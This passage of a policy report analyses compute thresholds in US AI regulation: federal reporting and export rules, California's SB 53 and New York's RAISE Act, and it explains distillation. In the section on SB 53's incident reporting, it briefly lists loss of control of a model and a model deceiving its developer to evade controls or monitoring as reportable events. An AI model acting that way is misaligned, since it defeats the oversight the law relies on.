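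The revocation ended the Commerce Department's instructions to collect reports on large models and clusters, to propose reporting on cloud companies' foreign customers, and to keep the thresholds up to date. The interim figures in section 4.2(b) lapsed too. But the rescinding order did not affect the powers Congress had granted to agencies, including those under the Defense Production Act. As long as Congress keeps that Act in force, a later president could bring back the reporting duty with a new order. In a March letter to the House of Representatives, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump noted that the national emergency over cyberattacks also remained in effect. It had been declared in an earlier order that the 2023 order amended.

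Revoking an order also doesn't automatically cancel what agencies have already done under it. On January 23, Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which required officials to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order. If an action conflicted with the new policy of "global AI dominance", the agency had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. By then, Commerce had written two rules that used the 10^26 figure, each with a different legal basis.

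### The proposed reporting rule

Commerce had already collected the reports once, through a mandatory survey that its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. The survey went to companies BIS had identified as developing or planning large models. BIS then proposed a permanent system, which the Federal Register (2024) published on September 11. A company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. BIS would have replied with questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. If a company reported activity in one quarter and had none afterward, it would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models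 and clusters, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

The proposal settled a measurement question that the order had left open. AI chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single step, and BIS specified that this step counts as two operations. A company that counted it as one would have reported a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations as 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. This counting method matches the standard formula for training compute.

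The proposed rule also changed what the threshold applied to, from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in the order to a "training run" above that figure, which may have created a gap. Read literally, the rule would not have covered a company that trained one model in two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations each, although the model would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 in total.

BIS kept the 10^26 figure but promised to update the thresholds as appropriate. It raised the minimum networking speed in its definition of a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and it moved biological models to a separate survey.

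Because the Defense Production Act concerns the industrial base that supports national defense, BIS had to justify the reports in those terms. It argued that military suppliers would build advanced models into their products, so the government needed to know how many companies were developing such models and how reliable and secure the models were. BIS cited three legal authorities: the act, a 2012 order that delegates the president's powers under it, and the 2023 order. Of these, Trump rescinded only the 2023 order in January 2025. BIS could perhaps have rewritten the rule to rely on the other two, but the proposal was meant to carry out section 4.2 of that order, and Trump had just told agencies to get rid of such work if it conflicted with the new policy.

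Commerce does not appear to have finalized the proposal or formally withdrawn it. Since a proposed rule binds nobody, the quarterly reports never became mandatory.

### The export rule for model weights

Commerce had already issued the other rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. Usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it required licenses to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced models. The weights category covered closed-weight models (those whose weights the developer has not published) trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The rule also covered some weights produced outside the United States.

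The threshold mattered much more here than in the 2023 order because it helped determine, along with the destination, whether a company needed a government license to export a model. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes three tiers of countries. Exports to the first tier needed no license, applications for the second would normally be approved, and applications for the third, which included China, would normally be denied.

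This rule remained in place after the 2023 order was revoked because Commerce had issued it under a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. In a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), the department called the requirements burdensome, said it had told its officials not to enforce them, and promised a regulation to formalize the rescission.

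A year later there was still no such regulation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the press release in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026). It found that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, and Commerce told GAO that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished replacing it. GAO also concluded that Commerce's decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

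Commerce had tried once to complete the rescission. It sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes the official agenda entry, under which BIS meant to rescind only "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule, so the control on model weights might have survived even if the final rule had been issued. Miller & Chevalier reported that by the summer BIS was planning a formal rescission by the end of September. The federal government had therefore stopped applying the 10^26 threshold well before it removed it from its regulations.

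### Copying the number instead of citing the order

An executive order directs federal agencies, so revoking one does not repeal a state law. But revocation can leave a state law with nothing to regulate if the law defines its scope by referring to the order. Suppose California had regulated "any model subject to reporting under section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110". From January 20, 2025, no model was subject to that reporting, so the law would arguably have covered nothing.

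Lawmakers can reduce this risk by referring to the order "as in effect on" a particular date, since a court can still look up the text of a revoked order. Without a date, a court would have to decide whether the legislature meant the order as it stood at the time of the vote or at some later time. A developer trying to avoid the law would have a reasonable case, and the state might spend years litigating it.

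The states avoided depending on the federal order by writing the number into their own legislation. SB 1047's definition repeats the order's phrase, "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", without citing the order, and California's later SB 53 uses the same phrase. The New York and Illinois laws also state the figure. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the rescission less than four months later would not have changed which models it covered. The bill required a state agency to consider federal thresholds when it set new figures from 2027, but it didn't make the California number depend on them. Congress could still displace the state laws with a federal statute.

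However, a state that copies the number doesn't get the updates that the 2023 order told Commerce to make. If a state had adopted whatever threshold Commerce set from time to time, its law would have followed the federal figure up or down, but it would now depend on a figure that Commerce no longer sets. Because the states copied the number, their thresholds don't depend on federal action, but the states must decide for themselves when the number is out of date.

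### The California Report's four kinds of threshold

California was already studying how to set thresholds. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a report on governing advanced AI. Their working group published a draft on March 18, 2025, received more than 60 comments and published the final version on June 17.

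*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any particular bill. It describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value, and sorts the possible quantities into four groups. The table summarizes the report's assessment.

| What the threshold measures | Example | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
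| The developer | Employees or revenue | Can spare small businesses | Can miss small companies with powerful models, and include large companies that only experiment with AI |
| The cost of development | Training compute or money | Developers can estimate it before training | Says little about how people will use the model |
| The model's capabilities | Results on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | Closely related to the risk of misuse | Available only after training, and it is unclear which tests to trust |
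| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Closely related to widespread harm | Available only after release, and developers of open models may not know it |

They recommend starting from the purpose of the law. If legislators want to protect startups, a threshold based on headcount or revenue may make sense. Legislators who want to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities should look at test results, and those worried about large-scale disruption should look at impact. Training compute doesn't correspond directly to any of these purposes, but policymakers use it as a stand-in for several of them at once.

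The case for using compute is mostly practical. If a rule about preparing training data depends on how many users a model attracts, the developer learns too late that it had to comply. Bommasani and colleagues also warn, citing an earlier AI policy in New York, that a law may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it applies to them. A cloud company can check how much compute a developer uses on rented chips, but there is no such outside check on a developer that trains models in its own data centers.

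Their conclusion was that thresholds based on training compute "should not be used alone". If policymakers use them at all, they wrote, compute may work best as a cheap first filter for deciding whom to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler had reached much the same view a year earlier, and the working group cites them. But two of its reasons had become more pressing by 2025:

- Developers were spending more compute on inference, the work a model does when it answers a question. A model can often give a better answer if it works on it for longer, and none of that compute counts toward the training total.
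- Distillation and synthetic data had made the total harder to calculate. A small model trained on the outputs of a large one can gain some of its abilities with far less compute, and it isn't obvious whether the large model's compute should count as well.

Between the draft and the final version, the working group strengthened its criticism of relying only on compute and added distillation to the discussion. Some people who commented on compute thresholds called them useful and necessary, and others wanted the report to reject them more firmly, but all acknowledged that the thresholds had significant flaws.

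The advice not to use compute alone leaves open what to combine it with. SB 1047 had added a cost condition, but dollars and operations both measure the cost of development, so the pair tells a regulator little more than either does separately. Of the two, Bommasani and colleagues preferred compute, because monetary costs are hard to compare across developers. (They describe SB 1047 as using a $100 million threshold and leave out that the final bill also required more than 10^26 operations.)

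A revenue test would add a different kind of information, but the working group was wary of that too and called generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". Its main example was DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that had built highly influential models. By headcount, even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small next to established companies in other industries. The group objected to customary business measures that ignore how the AI industry works, so it did not rule out every test based on the developer.

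The European Union's AI Act seems closest to what the working group had in mind. Its threshold of 10^25 operations is only the default, and regulators can also consider a model's size, training data, energy use, test results and number of business users. A scientific panel can alert them to risky models that the numbers miss. This handles unusual cases much better than a single figure, but it needs a regulator with the expertise to use that discretion, and companies are less certain in advance whether the rules will apply to them.

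### What happens to a threshold that nobody updates

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI writing in their own names, commented on the draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They thought critics were too hard on thresholds in general. Setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is also arbitrary, but governments set speed limits anyway.

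Arnold and Bernardo also reply to the objection about inference. If two models spend the same amount of compute on an answer, the one with more training compute still tends to do better, so training compute remains a good indication of ability. This argument is convincing for models built with similar methods at about the same time. It works less well for distilled models, which they concede are a real obstacle.

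Their main concern was updating, which they called "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". A fixed threshold can end up covering harmless models, missing dangerous ones, or both. As a rough example, suppose the largest training run uses 10^26 operations in one year, and the largest runs grow fourfold each year. Three years later the largest run uses 6.4 × 10^27 operations, and the law still covers every model in between, including some that long use has shown to be safe. Suppose also that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. By then a developer can match the original model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the law doesn't cover the new model, even though it is probably dangerous if the original was.

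Changing the threshold can't fix both errors, because raising it would exclude the harmless models but miss more of the dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. This is a good argument for another of Arnold and Bernardo's recommendations, combining compute with tests of what models can do. They also suggested exempting individual models, which would leave the threshold unchanged for everyone else. A model could qualify, for example, after months of use in which it has not contributed to the risk that the law addresses.

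They expected legislators to leave updating mechanisms out of California's AI laws unless someone championed them, "leading to predictable policy failures". As an example, they wrote that the final version of SB 1047 had no updating mechanism except an inflation adjustment. That is right about the $100 million figure but wrong about the compute figure, which a state agency would have reset every year from 2027.

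Arnold and Bernardo saw three reasons why legislators might resist updating the threshold. Companies dislike surprises, though regular reviews on a known schedule would help with that. The agency may lack the expertise to choose a sensible number, in which case money and access to experts would help. Legislators also fear that an agency will stretch the law beyond its purpose. To address this, Arnold and Bernardo proposed a clause that limits what an update can do, for instance by restricting the law to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a named risk. An agency could then lower the threshold to include a newly dangerous class of models, but couldn't extend a law about catastrophes to ordinary chatbots.

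The final California Report put more emphasis on updating the threshold than the draft had. It advised policymakers to make sure they could change the number quickly and could also replace training compute with a different measure. Wiener's SB 53, which the legislature passed that September, kept the 10^26 threshold and added an annual review.

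## California's SB 53 in 2025: a revenue test replaces the cost condition

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, a little over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The version the Senate passed 37 to 0 in May was mainly about protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster. On July 8, three weeks after the final California Report came out, Wiener added the 10^26 threshold, along with a requirement that large AI developers publish their safety protocols. The amended bill defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or started to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that this text had no dollar threshold, unlike SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act.

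The July 8 text also gave a reason for the number. A finding at the start of the bill stated that 10^26 operations captured the current frontier and "only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". The spending claim was already doubtful, since newer chips could bring the cost of such a run below $100 million. The Assembly's privacy committee deleted the finding a week later, and the enacted law doesn't explain the choice of 10^26.

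### From $100 million to $500 million

The revenue test came from the same committee, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. According to its analysis for a July 16 hearing, *SB 53* (2025), Wiener agreed that a large developer must also have had more than $100 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The committee cited the California Report's view that compute alone is an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate, and wanted to avoid burdening startups. It noted that Anthropic had used the $100 million figure nine days earlier in a proposal for transparency rules.

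This was a selective use of the California Report, which also raised concerns about tests based on developer size. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition made the same objection to the committee, again using DeepSeek as the example, and argued that the bill should focus on the model's risk.

The coalition also warned Wiener against going back to SB 1047's cost condition, and the report supported this position. (Another industry group, the Chamber of Progress, was still objecting to a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" in SB 53, probably from an earlier draft, since the July 8 text had no such threshold.) A revenue test avoids the main technical problems of the cost condition, because nobody has to decide which chip's price to use and the law's coverage doesn't shrink as computing gets cheaper.

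The September 2 amendments raised the figure to $500 million, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis of that text, *SB 53* (2025). Three days later, Wiener amended the bill again and split developers into two tiers. The changes were large enough that the Assembly sent the bill back to the privacy committee, as its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained at the September 11 hearing, which CalMatters transcribed in *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

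The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that hearing, *SB 53* (2025), lists a dozen ways the bill had become narrower since July, all "to address opposition concerns". The higher revenue figure is on the list, but the committee didn't explain why it should be $500 million. Its reason for the two tiers was that better-resourced companies would have stricter transparency duties, while every developer above the compute threshold would still have some basic ones.

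The table shows what the drafts would have required of three developers that have each trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the dates of the amendments.

| Text (2025) | $50 million revenue | $300 million revenue | $1 billion revenue | Who could change the definition from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | full duties | full duties | full duties | attorney general |
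| July 17 | none | full duties | full duties | attorney general |
| September 2 | none | none | full duties | attorney general |
| September 5 (final) | basic duties | basic duties | full duties | legislature only |

The last round of amendments restored duties for some developers, although the committee presented the September amendments as a narrowing. A company with $50 million in revenue had no duties under the July 17 and September 2 texts but has some under the enacted law.

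The September 5 text also covers fewer models. Under the July drafts, a company became a large developer by training one model above 10^26 operations, and its duties extended to its smaller foundation models unless its safety protocol explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk. The final law covers only models that are themselves above the threshold, so a model that OpenAI or Google trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is not covered, even though the company is. The change matters most for small models that a developer distills from its largest one.

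### The clause about smaller developers

The July drafts partly answered Newsom's complaint that small models might be just as dangerous as large ones. Under proposed section 22757.15(c), if the attorney general found that "less well-resourced developers", or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to promptly send the legislature a report with a proposal for managing that risk. The attorney general could not have extended the law to those developers without new legislation.

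The Chamber of Commerce's coalition thought this arrangement was inconsistent. The attorney general could redefine "large developer" by regulation, but the definition could cover only well-resourced companies at the frontier. If the evidence pointed to a small company, the attorney general could only write a report. The coalition argued that a law meant to adapt to the science should respond to all the evidence. It also didn't want the attorney general, whose office lacked expertise in the subject, to have unchecked power over the law's scope.

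The final law resolves the inconsistency by removing the attorney general's power over the definitions, and it also drops the clause about smaller developers. It still includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". No official has a specific duty to tell the legislature when that time has come. This is a real loss, because the clause would have required the state's own lawyers to give that warning without imposing duties on any small company.

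The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on September 12. Newsom signed it on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

### The definitions in section 22757.11

The law's coverage depends on a chain of definitions in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's public archive of AI laws, reproduces them.

A **foundation model** is an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences would probably fail at least one of these conditions, however much compute its training used. SB 53, like SB 1047, also omits the 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models.

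A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The definition does not depend on what the model can do or what it cost.

Under SB 53, a **frontier developer** is a person (which includes a company) who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to exceed the threshold. Because intended use counts, a company that starts a run planned for 3 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day. The 2023 order was unclear about whether planned training counted. SB 53's definition also has no end date, so a company that trained one frontier model in 2025 and then stopped training large models would remain a frontier developer. It would have few duties unless it released a modified version or had an incident to report.

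A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An **affiliate** is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. A frontier developer with $20 million in revenue is therefore large if its parent company has $5 billion. The committee's July amendments had counted only the developer's own revenue, so a corporate group could have stayed under the threshold by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with few sales. An investor with a small stake is presumably not an affiliate, but the section doesn't define "control", so it is unclear whether a company that is a developer's main investor, supplier and customer would be one.

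The test counts revenue from all of a developer's businesses but not money raised from investors. A retailer with $600 million in sales that trained a frontier model would be a large developer even if it had never sold an AI product. A startup that had raised $2 billion and spent $300 million of it on training would not be large if its sales the year before were only $50 million. SB 1047 would have covered that startup because its cost condition was based on what the developer spent on the model. Since the revenue test uses the previous year's figure, a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes large on January 1, 2027, whatever it releases in the meantime.

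### Which duties fall on whom

Under the final text of SB 53, a frontier developer has the duties in the middle column whatever its revenue. People often wrongly describe the law as one for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025), for example, says it "applies to companies with revenues exceeding $500 million that train a frontier model". The bill's supporters promised in a letter, which legislative analysts were still reprinting in September, that it would impose no burden on smaller companies, but this is also wrong about the final text.

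| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | no duty | write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | website, contact method, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions | summaries of risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, other steps taken under the framework |
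| Critical safety incidents | report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | the same |
| Risk from the company's own use of its models | no duty | send summaries of any assessments to the state, normally every three months |
| False or misleading statements | prohibited about catastrophic risk and its management | prohibited about compliance with the framework |
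| Whistleblowers | no retaliation against employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, and no rules that silence them | run an anonymous internal reporting channel |

The duties in the middle column are light. The report on a new model could fit on a page and doesn't have to mention risk. A developer can also comply by putting the same information in a model card, the document that companies usually publish with a release. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* makes the opposite mistake to Curl's. It says that every frontier developer must include summaries of risk assessments in the report, but only large ones have to.

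Incident reporting is the most substantial of the shared duties. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. These include theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Small developers must report such deception once they discover it, but the law doesn't require them to look for it.

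The claim that smaller companies are exempt is more accurate for penalties. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers and mentions none for the others. The analysis covers the whistleblower provisions separately and projects that the Labor Commissioner will bear some of the cost of enforcing them. A frontier developer with $50 million in revenue that never publishes its one-page report has broken the law but may face little or no penalty.

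SB 53's design is reasonable for a future with cheaper chips. If prices fall as Scharre forecast, many companies with modest revenue will be able to afford a run of 10^26 operations by 2029. SB 1047's cost condition would have exempted them. SB 53 still covers them, so the state can learn about serious incidents. But the state doesn't get the information that would help prevent an incident, because developers who are catching up with the leaders don't have to explain how they assess catastrophic risk.

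### Counting later training

The 2023 order did not specify whether training after the first large run counts toward the threshold, and SB 1047 gave fine-tuning its own figure of 3 × 10^25 operations. Under section 22757.11(i)(2), SB 53 counts the original training run, later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and any other "material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model toward a single total. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and is adjusted toward the attempts that score well. Because the rule counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, it probably includes the operations used to make those attempts as well as those used to adjust the model.

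Suppose a developer has trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and then spends another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning:

9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The result is a frontier model, and its maker is a frontier developer. If the company planned the second stage all along, it was a frontier developer from the start of the first run, because it already intended to use that much compute. If it decided on the second stage later, it became one when it began that stage intending to exceed the threshold. SB 53 clearly covers this model. The proposed federal reporting rule might not have covered it, because that rule applied to each "training run" separately.

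Operations are counted per model, so those used for separate versions shouldn't be added together. A developer that makes ten specialized copies of the 9 × 10^25 model, each with 5 × 10^24 operations of fine-tuning, has ten models at 9.5 × 10^25, all below the threshold. If it instead repeatedly fine-tunes one copy by the same amount, that copy's total reaches exactly 10^26 after the second round and exceeds it in the third.

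Now suppose the first developer publishes the weights of its 9 × 10^25-operation model and a different company does the extra 2 × 10^25 operations of training. The finished model has had the same training as before, but it is much less clear that anyone has duties under the law.

It is unclear whether this is a frontier model, because the statute counts "the original training run" without specifying whose. If anyone's run counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations and the model is covered. But the statute also refers to modifications that "the developer" applies. If that means the whole count must come from a single developer, the second company's total is only 2 × 10^25.

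Even if the model is covered, the second company probably isn't a frontier developer. That definition depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", and this company has used a fifth of the threshold. The first developer isn't one either, because it stopped at 9 × 10^25 and someone else applied the modification. On this reading the frontier model has no frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a report on it or tell the state if something goes wrong.

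Curl thinks the statute seems to count the original developer's compute. The text offers some support for this, since the definition of a frontier developer refers to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, and the state could argue that these include the rule for adding up compute. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which makes heavy use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Under this reading, Airbnb might become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, although advancing AI has nothing to do with its business. Airbnb might not be able to find out whether it qualified, because Alibaba had not disclosed how much compute it used.

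The drafting history supports the opposite reading. The July version counted modifications "to a preceding foundation model" without mentioning who made them, and could easily have covered a company in Airbnb's position. The final text added the words "the developer applies" and a requirement that the person has used, or intends to use, the necessary compute. The committee's analyses don't explain these additions. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had asked for a clarification that the original developer is not responsible for a model that others have modified, and "the developer applies" provides it. The compute requirement makes most sense as protection for the company doing the modifying. Without it, anyone who used 10^18 operations to fine-tune a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 would become a frontier developer. The legislature can't have intended that, since it was worried about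 "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier."

The narrower reading is probably right, but Curl notes that it would let companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI, which build applications on top of language models, offer products close to the frontier by fine-tuning open models while having few obligations. As a compromise, Curl proposes counting all the compute that went into a model but treating a company as a frontier developer only if AI development is a substantial part of its business. That would separate Google from Airbnb, but it would require a new definition of "substantial".

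The affiliate rule may also have left a gap, because it applies to revenue and not to compute. Under a literal reading, one subsidiary of a corporate group could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another could add 2 × 10^25, and neither would exceed 10^26 by itself. A court would probably be unsympathetic to a company that did this on purpose.

The statute also doesn't mention the compute spent on generating synthetic training data, on abandoned experiments, or on the larger "teacher" model in distillation. Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute, since otherwise a developer could train a large model and release only a small copy of it. This loophole is limited for a company that trains its own teacher with more than 10^26 operations, because the teacher already makes it a frontier developer. If the company is large, its framework must also cover risks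 from using the teacher internally. But it doesn't have to report on the small model that the public uses.

### The annual review in section 22757.14

By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must review three of the law's definitions (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer) and advise the legislature on whether to change them, but it can't change them itself. The July drafts would have let the attorney general change them by regulation, and SB 1047 would have given a state agency the same power. Under the final law, the legislature has to pass a new law even to adjust the threshold slightly.

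The change partly strengthened the updating process. Under the July text, the attorney general "may" adopt new definitions each year, and the Chamber of Commerce's coalition pointed out that this would have allowed the office to ignore the subject for five years. The coalition suggested that annual oversight by a legislative committee might be more reliable. The final law requires the review every year but makes the result advisory. Arnold and Bernardo had feared that California would have no updating mechanism, and SB 53 provides a partial one.

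The law gives the department a goal for each definition. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones. Taken literally, these goals favor raising the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, by contrast, expected that more efficient training might reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm, and thought the department could recommend criteria based on a model's capabilities. The statute's goals make such criteria harder to justify, because a dangerous model that took little compute to train may well be behind the frontier.

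The department must also consider input from academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, along with three practical qualities of a definition:

- **Early certainty.** Developers should be able to tell whether the law will cover them before they begin to train or deploy a model, if possible.
- **Simplicity.** It should be easy to work out who and what is covered.
- **Outside verifiability.** Someone other than the developer should be able to check.

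These criteria are close to the ones the California Report used to compare thresholds, and they favor compute over capability tests. Revenue also does well on the first two, because the relevant year is already over, though outsiders can't easily check a private company's accounts. The criteria leave out how well a definition tracks risk, where compute is weakest, so a department that followed them closely would have good reasons to keep something like the present rule.

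The review also loosely reconnects California's threshold to federal law. The department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and its recommendation "shall align" with a definition adopted in a federal law or regulation to the extent consistent with SB 53's purposes. The rescission of the 2023 order left no obvious definition to align with. The AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce has stopped enforcing, still contains the 10^26 figure but uses it to control exports. If Congress adopted a definition, the department would have to decide how much of it fits a law about transparency and catastrophic risk, and the legislature could still reject the recommendation.

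Aligning with one federal proposal would keep California's 10^26 threshold but replace its revenue test. The Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a July outline of a bill in Congress, still defines a frontier model as one above 10^26 operations, including those used in later substantial modifications. But the higher tiers would depend on how much a developer and its affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. The startup with $2 billion from investors and few sales might then count as large.

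So far the California Department of Technology has mostly been collecting opinions. On its page about the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department invited anyone interested to comment on the three definitions through an online form by June 1, 2026. It also announced information sessions on how to submit comments, started a mailing list, and reserved the right to publish responses with the senders' names. The State of California's register entry for the review, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no completed report as of August 2026.

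Even if the department proposes a new number by January 1, 2027, and the legislature adopts it that year, the change would normally not apply until January 1, 2028, two years after SB 53 took effect. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's limited scope but raises concerns about this kind of drift, and estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, by the start of 2028 a developer could use about 3.5 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 in January 2026, and would have no duties under the law.

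## New York's RAISE Act from 2025 to 2026: cost and distillation rules added, then removed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The RAISE Act's definitions were closer to those in SB 1047 than to those in SB 53, and they included a condition on cost but none on revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on December 19, 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to replace most of it. On March 27, 2026, she signed the replacement, which takes its definitions from SB 53. The table compares the bill texts.

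| | First draft, March 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended text, signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute | the same, but only the final training run counts toward the cost | a foundation model over 10^26 operations, including later training |
| Distilled models | any model distilled from a frontier model | only if its own compute cost over $5 million | no separate rule |
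| Who has the full duties | a developer with a frontier model costing over $5 million and over $100 million of compute spending on frontier models in total | a developer with a frontier model and over $100 million of compute spending on frontier models in total | a frontier developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates |

All three versions of the RAISE Act contain the 10^26 compute threshold, and the amendment removed the dollar condition attached to it. Summaries of the law often combine the versions. For example, one in the National Law Review lists the $500 million revenue test together with the $100 million cost condition and the distillation rule, although no version contains that combination.

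### The definitions that Hochul signed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version passed that June, defines a frontier model in two ways:

- an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million
- a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model of that kind, at a compute cost of more than $5 million

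The first definition, like SB 1047's, used average cloud prices at the start of training, so its effective compute threshold would also have risen as computing got cheaper. The New York State Senate's March draft counted all compute "used in training a model", while the June text counted only "the final training run". The change was probably meant to exclude experiments and failed attempts. But developers now train models in stages, and the last stage is often much cheaper than the first. A developer that spent $120 million on pre-training and $20 million on reinforcement learning could have argued that its final run cost only $20 million.

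The June text was broader than California's law in one respect, because it applied to any AI model, not only foundation models. It would have covered a protein model if a company had spent enough to train one with more than 10^26 operations.

The act imposed duties only on "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The spending condition was redundant for companies that trained an ordinary frontier model, which by definition cost more than $100 million in compute. It affected only companies that distilled other developers' models, but its effect on them was very large.

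### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer uses a large model, the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student. The developer gives the teacher many questions or pieces of text, records its output, and adjusts the student's parameters until the student produces similar output. The student has usually been pre-trained, so it can already process and generate text and mainly has to learn the teacher's skills.

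A developer with full access to the teacher can use more than its written answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the student can learn to match all of them. Training then minimizes

−Σ p(w) × log q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. In ordinary training, p is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for the others. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is". The ordinary method gives the student only the answer, Canberra. A teacher might put 90 percent on Canberra, 8 percent on Sydney and almost nothing on "banana", so the student also learns which mistakes are plausible.

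A company that can use the teacher only through a paid online service usually sees just the text of the teacher's answers, and trains the student on that text. The student gets less information from each example, but the method can still work very well, especially if the answers include the teacher's reasoning.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that the California Report used as an example, demonstrated this in January 2025. It released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and reported results close to those of OpenAI's best public reasoning model on mathematics and programming tests. It also released six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which it made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. DeepSeek found that a 32-billion-parameter model performed better when trained on R1's examples than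 when trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

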